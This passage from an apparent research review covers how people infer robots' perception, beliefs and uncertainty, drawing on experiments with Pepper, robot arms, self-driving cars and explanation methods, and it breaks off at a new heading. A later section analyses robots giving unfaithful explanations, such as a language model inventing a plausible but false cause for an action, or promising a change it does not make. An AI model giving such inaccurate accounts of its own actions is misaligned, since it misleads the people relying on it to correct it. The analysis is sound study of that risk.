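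Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, then ran four such experiments with 155 participants, who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. An experimenter put a ball in the left of two baskets in front of the robot. A curtain closed between the robot and the baskets, and the experimenter silently moved the ball to the right basket. When asked where the ball was, Pepper pointed with one arm. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at an arm before it moved. A glance at the left arm meant they expected Pepper to point to the old location, and a glance at the right arm meant they expected it to know about the move.

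Thirty people saw the video with a blackout curtain and another thirty saw it with a clear shower curtain. In the second experiment, thirty more people saw a video with the blackout curtain, but the containers had lids and made distinctive sounds as the experimenter moved the ball.

| Condition | Expected Pepper to know about the move | Expected Pepper not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout curtain, silent | 2 | 11 |
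| Clear curtain, silent | 6 | 4 |
| Blackout curtain, noisy containers | 8 | 0 |

With the silent blackout curtain, most predictions assumed that Pepper couldn't see through it (p = 0.022). With the clear curtain, six out of ten predictions assumed that it could, which Thellman and Ziemke interpret as a high level of uncertainty about what the robot could see. But ten predictions are too few to establish this, because the result is compatible with anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent of people expecting Pepper to see through the curtain. Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that they would have needed at least 30 predictions to detect a small or medium tendency. Comparing the two curtains directly gives a p-value of about 0.04, so participants probably took some account of the material.

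All eight predictions in the noisy condition assumed that Pepper had heard the move. Taken alone, this would be weak evidence, because the ball really was in that container and participants may simply have looked towards it. But only two of the 13 predictions went that way when the same curtain closed and the containers were silent, so the sounds probably made the difference. This is a lot to expect of a robot. Besides hearing the sounds, Pepper would have had to recognise which container made each one and work out what this meant for the ball. (The results section says that these participants looked at the left arm, which by the experiment's own logic would mean the opposite. The rest of the paper treats the result as evidence that they thought Pepper could hear, so "left" is probably a misprint.)

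Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people who meet a robot for the first time assume its senses are like their own. That assumption is often reasonable. A blackout curtain, for example, blocks most cameras too. The Pepper in the videos had no working vision, so the two experiments measured what people assumed about it, not how often such assumptions are wrong in practice.

The low number of predictions may also bias the results. On average, only 38 per cent of participants made a usable eye movement in a test trial, and in the noisy condition 22 of the 30 made none. People who glance at an arm early may be the ones with a firm expectation. If the others were unsure, the table overstates how confident people in general were about Pepper's senses. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias, but asking every participant for a prediction would.

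### Learning by watching

In the third experiment, the participants who had seen the silent videos watched further trials in which Pepper pointed to the ball correctly when the blackout curtain was used but not when the curtain was clear, as if its sight were the reverse of a person's. Only 26 per cent of predictions matched this behaviour in the first trial, compared with 64, 73, 75 and 69 per cent in the next four. The upward trend was significant (p = 0.003).

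Most of the improvement came after participants had seen a single answer, which is encouraging for a robot that lives with the same people for months. But later accuracy was still modest for a choice between two arms. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, 69 per cent correct would mean that 38 per cent knew.

It is also unclear what participants learned. Someone who watched Pepper succeed behind the blackout curtain may have concluded that it could see through cloth, or just that it always got the answer right. Both rules predict the same behaviour in these videos, but their predictions would differ if the experimenter hid the ball in a steel box or moved it in another room. Pepper was also perfectly consistent. People would probably take longer to learn what a robot can see if its camera detected a mug on some attempts and missed it on others.

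### Telling people what the robot can sense

The fourth experiment tested a quicker remedy. Before each of three videos, 32 participants read a message about the robot's senses, such as that it could see through structures that humans cannot. Another 33 watched the same videos without the messages. With the messages, 24 of 38 predictions were correct (63 per cent), compared with 16 of 36 without them (44 per cent), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.106). Accuracy was significantly higher with the messages in the blackout-curtain trial, by 42 percentage points (p = 0.020), but not in the clear-curtain or noisy trials.

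Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might have limited value before a first encounter. However, the overall result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 41. They would have needed about 107 predictions in each group, nearly three times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. The gain in the blackout trial is also uncertain, because it was one of three separate tests and its p-value would rise to 0.06 after a standard correction for multiple tests.

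The messages may also have been hard to use. They mentioned "structures" rather than curtains, so participants had to work out how they applied to the scene. The message before the first trial said that the robot could see through opaque structures, but the one before the last trial said that it could not. Each message described "the robot you are about to see", yet participants saw a Pepper every time. A fairer test of whether telling people helps would have the robot say "I can't see behind the kettle" just as someone is about to put a mug there.

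Thellman and Ziemke tested only one type of robot, on video, and the participants' average age in each group was between 24 and 26. They argue that the results probably apply more widely, because two decades of research on false beliefs suggest that people reason in much the same way about a doll, a drawing or a real person. But people can imagine that a doll sees as they do. With an unfamiliar robot, they have to decide whether it does, and the research on dolls doesn't show how they would decide.

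### Beliefs about beliefs

The child who swapped the mugs may have been tricking the robot. If the robot then pauses, one observer may think it has lost track of the mug, while another may think it suspects the child. A belief about the mug's location is first-order, and a belief about what the child is thinking is second-order.

*The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (Thellman and de Graaf, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 155 people watched someone try to deceive the robot Pepper. While the robot was looking away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent of participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. These participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when negotiating over resources.

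The second finding suggests that a mistaken attribution can affect how people treat a robot, but it doesn't show whether the attribution came before the behavior. People who are quick to see suspicion in a robot may also be quick to refuse a bad deal from anyone.

Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs, so these participants expected more of Pepper than such a robot can deliver. Some experimental robots, however, do track and correct a person's false beliefs. Thellman and de Graaf also doubt that reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, can correct such mistakes. They cite a computer model of how five-year-olds reason about beliefs. Given an explanation of why an answer was wrong, a version that stored past examples was more likely to move up to second-order reasoning, while a version based on reinforcement learning could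 not use the explanation. This is a reason to try other methods, but a model of children's reasoning is only indirect evidence about what would work in a robot.

### What a robot's appearance leads people to expect

Pepper has a head, a face and two arms, which may encourage people to assume that it has human senses. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) compared three robots that differ much more widely in human likeness. On a scale from 0 to 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm with a gripper, scores 10. NAO scores 46, and Nadine, a robot made to look like a real woman, scores 97.

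Each of 180 people in the United Kingdom saw a picture of one of these robots and ten household actions, and said what explanation they would expect from the robot for each action. Many of the 1,800 answers attributed a mental capacity to the robot, such as seeing creases in a fabric or wanting to look after the user's health. The share was 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for NAO and 74 per cent for Nadine. The correlation between attributing a mental capacity to a robot and the robot's human likeness was significant but weak (0.18).

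Appearance therefore made only a modest difference, and participants gave mostly mental explanations even for the least human-looking robot. The task may have encouraged these answers, since Kopecka and Such introduced every robot as autonomous and asked "Why did the robot do it?" Participants were still selective about which capacities they mentioned, with only four answers referring to feelings and two to a choice between alternatives.

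They also used machine language, such as "scanned" or "used a sensor", more often for the Toyota robot than for the other two. This wording is relevant to the perceptual belief problem. If a robot says "I didn't see the mug", people may imagine that it sees as humans do, whereas "my camera didn't detect the mug" gives them a reason to ask what the camera can detect. Kopecka and Such suggest that robots could use less human language when people are likely to overestimate their abilities. Their study can't show whether this would work, because they asked which explanations people expected, not which ones helped.

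### Making perception visible

Another approach is to make the robot's perception visible, for example by turning its camera towards an object before its arm moves. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, studied how closely the arm has to follow the camera. Participants sorted coloured squares by pressing a left or right key, while a simple robot with a camera for a head stood at one side of the screen. Each square appeared above or below the centre, which put it on the robot's left or right. People who spontaneously took the robot's viewpoint should have been slightly faster when a square on the robot's left required the left key, or one on its right required the right key.

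After each response, the camera tilted towards the square and an arm reached for it. The delay between the two movements varied across nine groups of 24 people. Participants were 10 milliseconds faster on matching trials when the camera and arm moved together, 9 when the arm followed after 200 milliseconds, 7 after 400 and 5 after 600. The advantage was not significant at longer delays or when the arm moved first. In a second experiment with 144 people, the arm sometimes reached the wrong way. The advantage was 10 milliseconds when the arm was always right and 7 when it was right 90 per cent of the time, but was not significant at 80 per cent or below.

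Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot's perceptual cue should come no more than 600 milliseconds before the action and match it at least 90 per cent of the time. These limits are less precise than they seem. The advantage at 600 milliseconds was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the lack of a significant result at 800 doesn't show that the effect ends there. The reaction times also show only that people took the robot's viewpoint, not that they would correctly judge what a robot had seen.

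Hu and colleagues add that the cue need not come from a working sensor, so symbolic eyes or a light would do. This advice could make the perceptual belief problem worse. Suppose a robot's animated eyes turn towards a child while the kettle blocks the view of the sensor it uses to detect people. A parent who sees the eyes turn will reasonably conclude that the robot has noticed the child.

### Sound and the position of the hand

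Sound can affect what people see a robot do. In *Sonic Sleight of Hand* (Currie, Giannaccini and Bach, 2024), participants watched Pepper's hand reach forward or draw back until it suddenly disappeared, then clicked where they had last seen it. A motor sound stopped 100 milliseconds before or after the movement ended. With the longer sound, participants placed the hand further along its path, even though the images were identical. The sound also affected their judgments when they compared the hand's last position with still images instead of clicking.

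Observer models such as Dragan's assume that the person sees the robot's hand where it really is. If a fan keeps running after the arm has stopped, the hand may seem closer to one of the mugs than it is, and the person will overestimate the robot's progress towards that mug.

People may not learn to correct this error the way they learned about Pepper's sight. They are usually unaware that they are combining sound with vision, so Currie and colleagues expect the illusion to persist unless specific feedback or a serious mistake reveals it. The researchers used a smooth recording of consumer motors because Pepper's own clicks and squeaks were hard to lengthen or shorten. A real robot's noise may therefore have a larger or smaller effect.

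### Does a learned robot have beliefs?

All this research seems to assume that a robot has a goal or belief that people can infer correctly. In a POMDP planner, the belief is a set of stored probabilities that an engineer can read, but a vision-language-action model may contain nothing that an engineer could identify as the belief that the mug is on the left. If the model has no such belief, it is unclear what it would mean for a person to infer its belief correctly.

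Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, raises a similar doubt about agents that contain large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text, and Montese suspects that this training makes it harder to trace reliably how an input leads to a purpose and then to an output.

One reply draws on Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. On this view, attributing a goal to a robot is justified if it helps people predict the robot's behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. Thellman and Ziemke contrast a thermostat with a chess computer, both examples from the literature. Saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 73 degrees adds nothing, because its operation is easy to understand without mentioning desires. But the chess computer's moves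 are practically impossible to predict without taking the intentional stance.

Whether a robot's mental states are real makes no difference to predictions of its behaviour. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* that, on this view, two people who attribute the same beliefs and desires to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks the robot really has them. For example, the Pepper robot in the curtain experiments had no working vision, but anyone who treated it as able to see through the blackout curtain would have predicted its answers correctly.

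Dennett also describes a design stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour from what it was designed to do. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) use the design and intentional stances to explain why people can regard a social robot as a mere artefact and still be willing to interact with it as if it were a real agent.

Researchers can apply the reply to learned robots by estimating intentions from behaviour alone. Montese describes a method called intention-aware policy graphs, which records what an agent does in each situation and how the situation then changes. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and ends up in situation $s'$ is

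$$P(s', a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The researcher then proposes a desire, such as grasping the left mug. The strength of the agent's intention in a given situation is the probability that it will go on to fulfil that desire, summed over every sequence of steps that ends in fulfilling it. If a robot arm grasped the left mug in 80 of 100 recorded reaches that passed through a certain point, its intention at that point is 0.8. The calculation doesn't require access to the arm's software.

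A low intention value is ambiguous, because the robot may not be trying to get the mug or may be bad at getting it. Montese is developing a second measure, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. Suppose a robot's intention value is 0.4. If the highest possible value is 0.5, the robot is doing nearly all it can to get a mug that is hard to grasp. If the highest is 0.95, the robot is probably doing something else.

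### Where the intentional stance fails

Dennett replied that an attribution is justified only where it improves predictions, and Thellman and Ziemke noted in 2019 that researchers had hardly tested whether attributions to robots do so. In their own experiments a year later, people often predicted badly until they had seen the robot, Pepper, act. They knew from the task what Pepper was trying to do, but not what it could see. To attribute the right belief to Pepper, they needed to know something about its sensors, which are part of its design.

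The stance can also mislead people about accidents. In a doctoral dissertation, Zerka (2023) found that people were at least as likely to read intention into ambiguous accidental behaviour in robots as in humans, perhaps because they see robots as deliberate, programmed machines. If a mug slips out of a robot's gripper because its handle is smooth, someone who recognises the cause can predict that the robot will hold on to a mug with a rough handle, but someone who thinks the robot dropped it on purpose has little reason to expect that.

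Attributing a single goal to a robot can lead to wrong predictions even when its behaviour is deliberate. In one of Montese's examples, a self-driving car is about to change lanes but brakes when another vehicle cuts in. A person who attributes only the goal of changing lanes wouldn't predict the braking, because the car is also trying to avoid collisions. Montese notes that current methods for explaining an agent's purposes generally assume it has one goal or pick the most probable goal from a list.

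When a robot's behaviour is learned, several goals may fit everything people have seen it do. For example, a robot arm whose training examples always showed the requested mug beside the kettle may have learned to fetch that mug, or to fetch whatever stands beside the kettle. Both descriptions predict its behaviour equally well until somebody moves the kettle, so its past success gives people no reason to prefer the right one. People can switch to the description that works better, as Dennett might suggest, only after the robot has brought the wrong mug.

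People want to explain a robot's mistakes as well as predict its actions. If a robot reaches for the wrong mug, the person has to decide whether to repeat the request or show the robot where the right mug is now. That depends on whether the robot misinterpreted the request or had an outdated location for the mug, even if it has nothing that a philosopher would call a belief.

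## Experiments on robots that show doubt or explain themselves

When a robot reaches for the wrong mug, it could help the person decide how to correct it by showing that it is unsure or saying what it believes. Many experiments on such signals measure how much people like or trust the robot, which is a poor measure of whether they understood it. A person who correctly learns that a robot is unsure should trust it less on that occasion.

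### Showing doubt through movement

Robot arms often have no face, voice or screen, but people can see them move. Hough and Schlangen (2017) made a robot's speed depend on its confidence. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes related work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that pauses and changes of speed altered how confident an arm seemed even when its path stayed the same. The timing also affected what people assumed about the object the arm was handling. A slow approach to a mug might therefore suggest either that the robot doubts its choice or that the mug is full.

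Kwon and colleagues (2018) worked on robots that know what to do but physically can't do it. Their software plans a movement that shows what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. A robot too weak to lift a full kettle, for instance, might grip the handle and try to pull upwards. Bector and colleagues point out that incapability is different from perceptual uncertainty, because a robot can be strong enough to lift either of two mugs and still not know which one to take.

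They describe an unsure robot's movement along two dimensions. Commitment is how far the robot moves towards its goal or away from it, and vigilance is how much of its movement goes into monitoring and gathering information. Let $v$ be the hand's velocity, $\hat{g}$ the direction to the target and $\|g\|$ the distance to it. The two dimensions then correspond to two rates:

$$\rho = v \cdot \hat{g}, \qquad \|\omega\| = \frac{\|v^{\perp}\|}{\|g\|}$$

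The first, $\rho$, is the speed at which the hand approaches the target, and is negative when the hand retreats. The second, $\omega$, depends on $v^{\perp}$, the sideways part of the velocity, and measures how fast the hand circles the target to view it from new angles. A hand that moves straight at a mug at 10 centimetres per second has $\rho = 10$ and $\omega = 0$. If it circles the mug at the same speed from half a metre away, $\rho$ is zero and $\omega$ is about 11 degrees per second.

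A confident robot has high commitment and low vigilance, while a curious one has high levels of both. A hesitant robot alternates between advancing and retreating, and a fearful one withdraws and stays watchful. The fifth state is inactivity, in which the robot neither acts nor monitors. Bector and colleagues did not test it, because an arm that doesn't move expresses nothing in particular. An observer couldn't tell whether it had given up or was switched off.

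In the experiment, 55 people watched four animations of an arm approaching an object. For each animation, they chose a description from the four remaining states, "none" and "other".

| Intended state | What the arm did | Chose the intended state |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Approached directly, with one pause | 85% |
| Curious | Approached while swinging 20 degrees to the side | 53% |
| Hesitant | Paused five times and retreated slowly three times | 62% |
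| Fearful | Paused four times, shivered and retreated abruptly once | 69% |

Random choice among six options would be right 17 per cent of the time. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is too low, because participants saw all four animations together and could work by elimination. Someone who had matched the confident and fearful arms would have two likely labels left for two animations, and could get each right half the time by guessing. The result for curiosity is barely better than that. However, participants had described each arm in their own words before they saw the options, so elimination can't explain those descriptions. The most frequent words were "confident", "curious" and "scared" for the confident, curious and fearful arms, and "confused" for the hesitant arm.

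The most common mistakes were taking the curious arm for a hesitant one (13 people) and the hesitant arm for a fearful one (14 people). Both would matter in the kitchen. A curious robot is still making progress and is best left alone, whereas a hesitant robot may need someone to tell it which mug to take. Someone who thinks the hesitant robot is afraid may instead look for a danger that isn't there.

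Participants also compared pairs of animations that differed in a single feature. Of the 55 participants, 54 found the arm more hesitant when it retreated five times than when it retreated once. But longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach made the hesitant arm look more hesitant and the fearful arm look more fearful. These features seem to show that something is wrong more clearly than they show what it is.

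A person who recognises that a robot is hesitating still doesn't learn why. The robot may have misheard the request or lost sight of a mug. The researchers also set the animated movements by hand, without a robot that perceived anything, so the "correct" answer was the label the designers had in mind. A real robot would have to choose its movements based on its own estimate of its doubt. If that estimate were too low, the robot would move confidently towards the wrong mug, and people would read the movement as confident, as the designers intended.

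### Showing confidence on a display

A robot can show its confidence as a number on a display, but not through movement. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, compared displays with movement using a self-driving car in virtual reality. The 26 participants stood beside a street at night and judged whether it was safe to cross. In two conditions, the car braked steadily, and a screen on its front showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90 or 20 per cent.

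In the other two conditions, the car showed no number and signalled its confidence by braking unevenly. The confident version slowed from 11 to 4 metres per second, sped up to 6 and then stopped. The unsure version slowed to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped. In all four conditions, the car gave way and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.

Participants rated the screen as easier to notice and more intuitive than the braking, and they felt safer with it. But in interviews they disagreed about what each signal meant. Seven people thought the number on the screen showed confidence or certainty, six thought it showed the accuracy of the detection, and four thought it showed the car's battery level. Seven mentioned uncertainty or hesitation when they described the uneven braking. Others thought the car had a system error (three people), had changed its mind (three) or was confused (two).

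On average, participants judged the car with the screen to be more certain than the car that braked unevenly, even when the screen showed only 20 per cent. Luo and colleagues suggest that steady braking made the car seem certain. Only the cars with a screen braked steadily, so steady braking may also partly explain why participants rated them higher on safety and trust.

One participant said they would cross if the car showed 90 per cent and wait if it showed 20. Others said they would wait for 100. The results concern people's impressions, not their decisions to cross. They also can't show whether people relied on the car to the right degree, because it stopped every time, whatever number it showed. To test calibration, researchers would need a car that often fails to stop when it shows 20 per cent and nearly always stops when it shows 90. They would then have to check whether people learn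 to wait at 20 and cross at 90. Virtual reality would allow this without endangering anyone.

Studies of robots in lower-stakes tasks are less favourable to displays of uncertainty. Schömbs and colleagues (2024) studied a robot arm that helped people make decisions. Luo and colleagues report that trust in the arm stayed high whether it showed its uncertainty explicitly or through movement, and whether its confidence was high or low. Bector and colleagues cite the same study as showing that people's judgements depended on both the form of the display and its embodiment. In a 2025 study of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues, showing confidence made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

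Luo and colleagues attribute the steady trust in the robot arm to the lower stakes. Steady trust could also mean that the signals failed, because people who trust a robot equally whether it is sure or unsure haven't learned when to rely on it. But people may trust a robot in general because it shows doubt, and still check the suggestions it is unsure about. We would need to look at people's decisions to know which is true.

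People also need to know what to do with the number. Suppose again that the right mug is worth +1 and the wrong one −4, and that the person can spend 0.2 on checking and then be certain of getting the right one. If the robot is right with probability $p$, leaving it alone is worth $p - 4(1 - p)$, and checking is worth 0.8. Checking is better if

$$5p - 4 < 0.8$$

which means whenever $p$ is below 0.96. If the wrong mug costs only 1, the threshold falls to 0.9. A display of 93 per cent should therefore prompt a check when the wrong mug is full of hot tea, but not when it is empty. Somebody who understands the number perfectly can still make the wrong decision if they treat everything above 90 per cent as safe.

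### Choosing what to say

A robot that plans with a POMDP already stores its beliefs and the value of each action, so software can turn them into sentences. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues generated explanations this way and measured both people's trust in the robot and how often they made correct decisions. Both measures matter because a persuasive explanation of a wrong belief could increase trust and make decisions worse.

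The robot in the earlier mug example could truthfully say that it is 80 per cent sure about the left mug, that its speech recogniser is right 80 per cent of the time, or that taking the wrong mug would be a serious mistake. The first statement shows how much doubt there is, the second suggests that repeating the request could help, and the third explains why the robot asked. Replacing the numbers with words adds some ambiguity. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020) found that people's understanding of phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" corresponds systematically but imperfectly to numerical probabilities.

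A robot with a long plan also has to decide what to mention first. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the parts of the plan that would most increase the listener's probability for the true plan. In a simplified form, the information gained from a statement $o$ is

$$IG(o) = \log_2 P(\text{plan} \mid o) - \log_2 P(\text{plan})$$

For example, suppose a robot is making tea, and the listener thinks tea, coffee and cocoa are equally likely. "I will fill the kettle" fits all three, so the probability of tea stays at one third. If only tea and cocoa need milk, "I will fetch the milk" raises the probability to one half, a gain of 0.58 bits of information. "I will fetch the tea caddy" raises it from one third to one, a gain of 1.58 bits. The method never selects an action that isn't in the plan, because a listener who believed the statement would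 rule out the true plan.

Ten participants tested the method in 12 scenarios on a screen. A simulated warehouse robot had to pick up two objects and leave through one of three doors. It revealed its plan one action at a time, and after each action the participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. When the robot revealed the most informative actions first, 85 per cent of their predictions were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half the plan when the robot revealed its actions in reverse, and nearly all of the plan when it revealed them in the order it would perform them.

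This experiment measured whether people inferred the right goal, so it is more relevant to the inference claim than ratings of clarity are. However, the informative order began with statements such as "I will grab a red circle", which named parts of the goal. A robot that announced its two objects and its exit might have done as well without calculating information gain. The result is therefore stronger evidence against narrating a plan from the beginning than for measuring information gain. The calculation would be more useful if the listener already knew the goal but not some less obvious fact.

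### Asking the person

A robot can both reveal its doubt and help resolve it by asking a question. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 people aged 74 to 90. A robot arm scratched their forearms, fed them applesauce and wiped their arms with a cloth. While it worked, they could tell it to change its position, speed or force.

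A large language model interpreted each command. If the command was clear, the robot changed its movement and said so. If it was unclear, as with "This doesn't feel good", the robot kept its plan and asked a question. It did this after 17 per cent of everything participants said. The experiment compared this robot with a silent version that obeyed clear commands but neither confirmed nor questioned them, and with a version that listened, paused and carried on exactly as before.

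All participants preferred the talking robot to the silent one. They rated it as more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and said they could better tell what had changed in its movement. Opinions of the confirmations were mixed, and one participant thought they could become annoying over time, but everyone saw the point of the questions. Ratings of task success and control did not differ significantly between the two versions, possibly because both were already high, so questions might still help with harder tasks.

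Wang and colleagues kept the questions open so that users would stay in control of how they expressed a change. An open question shows the person that the robot didn't understand, but not where the difficulty is. A question like "Did you say left or right?" would reveal which two possibilities the robot is considering, making it easier to answer and giving the person a better picture of what the robot believes. But a person who wanted neither option may accept one to avoid a longer conversation.

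### When doubt persuades

In one set of experiments, people were more willing to agree with a robot when it sounded unsure. In *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* (Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2013), students read puzzles aloud to a humanoid robot called Lucas through a tablet. One puzzle stated that if James does regular aerobic exercise, he strengthens his heart, and that he did not strengthen it. Lucas might then suggest that James had a congenital heart defect.

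The robot gave all 38 students the same explanations, but for half of them it had wide-open eyes and made remarks such as "That's easy", while for the others it had a furrowed brow and made remarks such as "Hmm, that's a tough one". Students accepted 75 per cent of explanations from the unsure robot and 63 per cent from the confident one. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.04, in a test for a difference in one direction only), though the difference was also significant in a second analysis that allowed for variation between people and puzzles.

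In a second experiment with 45 students, Lucas sometimes gave a logical deduction instead of an explanation, such as that James did not do regular exercise. The unsure manner made explanations more acceptable, but not deductions. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people take doubt as a sign that the speaker has thought hard and considered alternatives. This would help with an explanation, which must go beyond the stated facts, but not with a deduction that follows directly from them.

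Any such interpretation was mistaken in this experiment, because every response was a recording and the furrowed brow was not evidence of careful thought. The students also had no correct explanation to find, since the puzzle included no information about why James's heart was no stronger. The experiment shows that an unsure manner can influence whether people agree, but not that it helps them agree with what is correct.

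This seems to conflict with the use of doubt as a warning, possibly because the doubt was about different things. A display of 20 per cent confidence means that a particular conclusion is probably wrong, whereas "that's a tough one" only means that the problem is hard, and the speaker may have solved it. A kitchen robot that says "Hmm, that was hard to hear, but I think you want the right-hand mug" could express real doubt and still discourage the person from correcting it. "I may have the wrong mug" would be safer, although these experiments did not compare the two phrasings.

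### Correcting a person's false belief

Sometimes the person is mistaken and the robot is right. A robot that keeps track of what the person believes could notice this and correct them. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, tested the idea online with 110 people and a simulated robot that tidied away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants first saw where the toys were. Fog then covered the scene, and the toys changed places. The researchers compared four versions of the robot:

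- One took account of both what the person wanted and what they believed. When it found the wrong toy, it said that someone had moved the toys and asked whether to go to the other place.
- One took account only of the person's belief, so it reported the swap but didn't ask what to do.
- One followed the person's choice of where to start and didn't mention the swap.
- One ignored both and only said that it was picking up the object.

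Participants rated the two robots that reported the swap as significantly more transparent than the other two. (The paper prints the same test statistic for three of these comparisons with three different p-values, so some of the figures must be misprints.) The transparency score combined three questions about how well people understood the robot, how well they could predict it and whether it behaved as they expected. It didn't measure whether they knew where the toys were.

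The comparison also can't show that the robot needed to model the person's beliefs. In this task, a robot with no such model could have said much the same things by announcing every change it noticed. If the person had watched the toys move, that simpler robot would still have announced the change, while one that tracked beliefs would have said nothing.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a sushi-making task by Buehler and colleagues. People helped by a robot that considered their beliefs recovered much earlier from being unaware of something than people who received no information. The help affected behaviour as well as opinion. However, a human operator secretly controlled the robot, so the study shows that well-chosen messages can help, but not whether a robot can choose them.

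The result was very different when a robot contradicted people directly. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, analysed results from 98 people who had to find three coloured balls with the robot Pepper. Each participant saw which box each ball was in, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were away, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. When the participant came back and asked for a ball, Pepper pointed to a box. If the participant objected, Pepper either went along with them or explained that they were mistaken, depending on their group.

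Only 8 of the 50 people Pepper corrected accepted the correction. Some said the correction surprised them and made them suspicious, and others said they trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted a fuller explanation of what might have happened. Correcting people's mistakes, rather than going along with them, made no significant difference to trust in Pepper or to ratings of its warmth and competence.

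People who refused may have inferred correctly that Pepper believed the ball was in another box and concluded that Pepper was wrong, so their refusals don't show that they misunderstood it. This limits how well such experiments can test the inference claim, which doesn't require people to agree with the robot. But a designer who wants to prevent mistakes needs people to both understand the robot's belief and accept it, because a person who understands Pepper's belief and rejects it will still open the wrong box.

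Rejecting the correction may even have been reasonable, given what people knew. Let $m$ be the probability they gave to the ball having moved before Pepper spoke. Suppose they thought that Pepper would report a move 80 per cent of the time if there had been one, and 20 per cent of the time if there hadn't. After the correction, the probability that the ball has moved is

$$\frac{0.8m}{0.8m + 0.2(1 - m)}$$

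Someone who has seen the ball go into the box and has no reason to suspect a trick might start with $m = 0.02$. The correction raises $m$ to only 0.08, so they should keep their original choice. If they had started at 0.2, the correction would have raised $m$ to 0.5.

The fuller explanation that participants asked for could raise $m$ itself. Hellou and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the participant was completing the questionnaire. This would explain how a ball people had seen in one box could be in another, and how the robot could know. Evidence that Pepper's eyesight is reliable would help too, but with $m$ starting at 0.02, people would need to think Pepper is right about 98 per cent of the time before they should be evenly divided.

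The 8 people who accepted the correction gave Pepper significantly higher ratings for moral trust than the 42 who refused. Hellou and colleagues suggest that successful corrections may increase this kind of trust, but people already inclined to trust robots may have been more willing to accept them. Some of those who accepted said they did so because technology is precise. They chose the right box, but the same reasoning would have led them to the wrong one if Pepper had been mistaken.

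### Explanations that do not match the cause

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the robot's action. Suppose a robot takes the wrong mug because it misheard the request, and a language model given only the camera image generates the explanation that the requested mug looked dirty. This explanation is fluent and plausible but not faithful. The person washes the mug, which does nothing to fix the mishearing, so the robot makes the same mistake the next time.

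This can easily happen when one piece of software chooses the action and another describes it. Connecting the two more closely reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In the assistive robot that Wang and colleagues built, the same language model writes both the change to the movement and the sentence that the user hears. But the model receives a description of the planned movement that lists nearby body parts and omits the arm's speed. Other software then limits the speed to 10 centimetres per second. The robot could therefore say it will move faster when it is already at its limit. Wang and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their results don't compare what the robot said with how it then moved.

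Their participants might not have noticed if the robot had promised a change and not made it. When the version that ignored every command scratched them, people could tell that the tool hadn't reached the right place, and they rated its success very low. When the same version wiped their arm, at least three quarters of the ratings were 5 or higher out of 7, and they did not differ significantly from those for the robot that did change its force. Some participants may have been content with the original pressure, but others said they had felt the changes they asked for. The robot paused after each command, which may have suggested that it was obeying. It did not speak, and a fluent "I'll press a little harder" could well have strengthened that impression.

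False statements are easier to catch when people can see the result. In the toy experiment, the robot that followed people's choice without mentioning the swap said it was picking up the object they had suggested, although a different toy was now in its place. Participants said they understood this robot less well than the two that reported the swap, perhaps because they noticed the wrong toy or because the robot didn't explain why it was there. A mistaken account of what the robot heard or believed is harder to catch because people can't check it against the software.

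An explanation can persuade people without leading them to a correct inference. Suppose 60 of every 100 explanations are faithful, and people accept 63 per cent of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones. They form about 38 true beliefs and 25 false ones. If an unsure manner raises acceptance to 75 per cent, as it did for Lucas, they form 45 true beliefs and 30 false ones. The robot has become more persuasive, but people are no better at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. To measure that ability, researchers would have to include some unfaithful explanations and subtract their acceptance rate from that of the faithful ones.

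Researchers can also check a robot's explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the robot says it took the wrong mug because the other one was dirty, but still takes the wrong mug after somebody has washed the other, the dirt was not the reason. They could test listeners in a similar way by asking what the robot will do when both mugs are clean but the kettle is boiling. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the robot to take the right mug, while someone who had correctly inferred that it misheard the request over the kettle would expect another mistake.

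## Observations of robots among the public

The people who watched Pepper behind a curtain, or named the mood of a hesitating robot arm, had agreed to take part in a study and knew they were supposed to watch the robot. People who come across a robot in the street have not agreed to take part and may be late for a lecture. They have not been told what the robot is for or given a list of answers to choose from.

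### A robot stuck at a puddle

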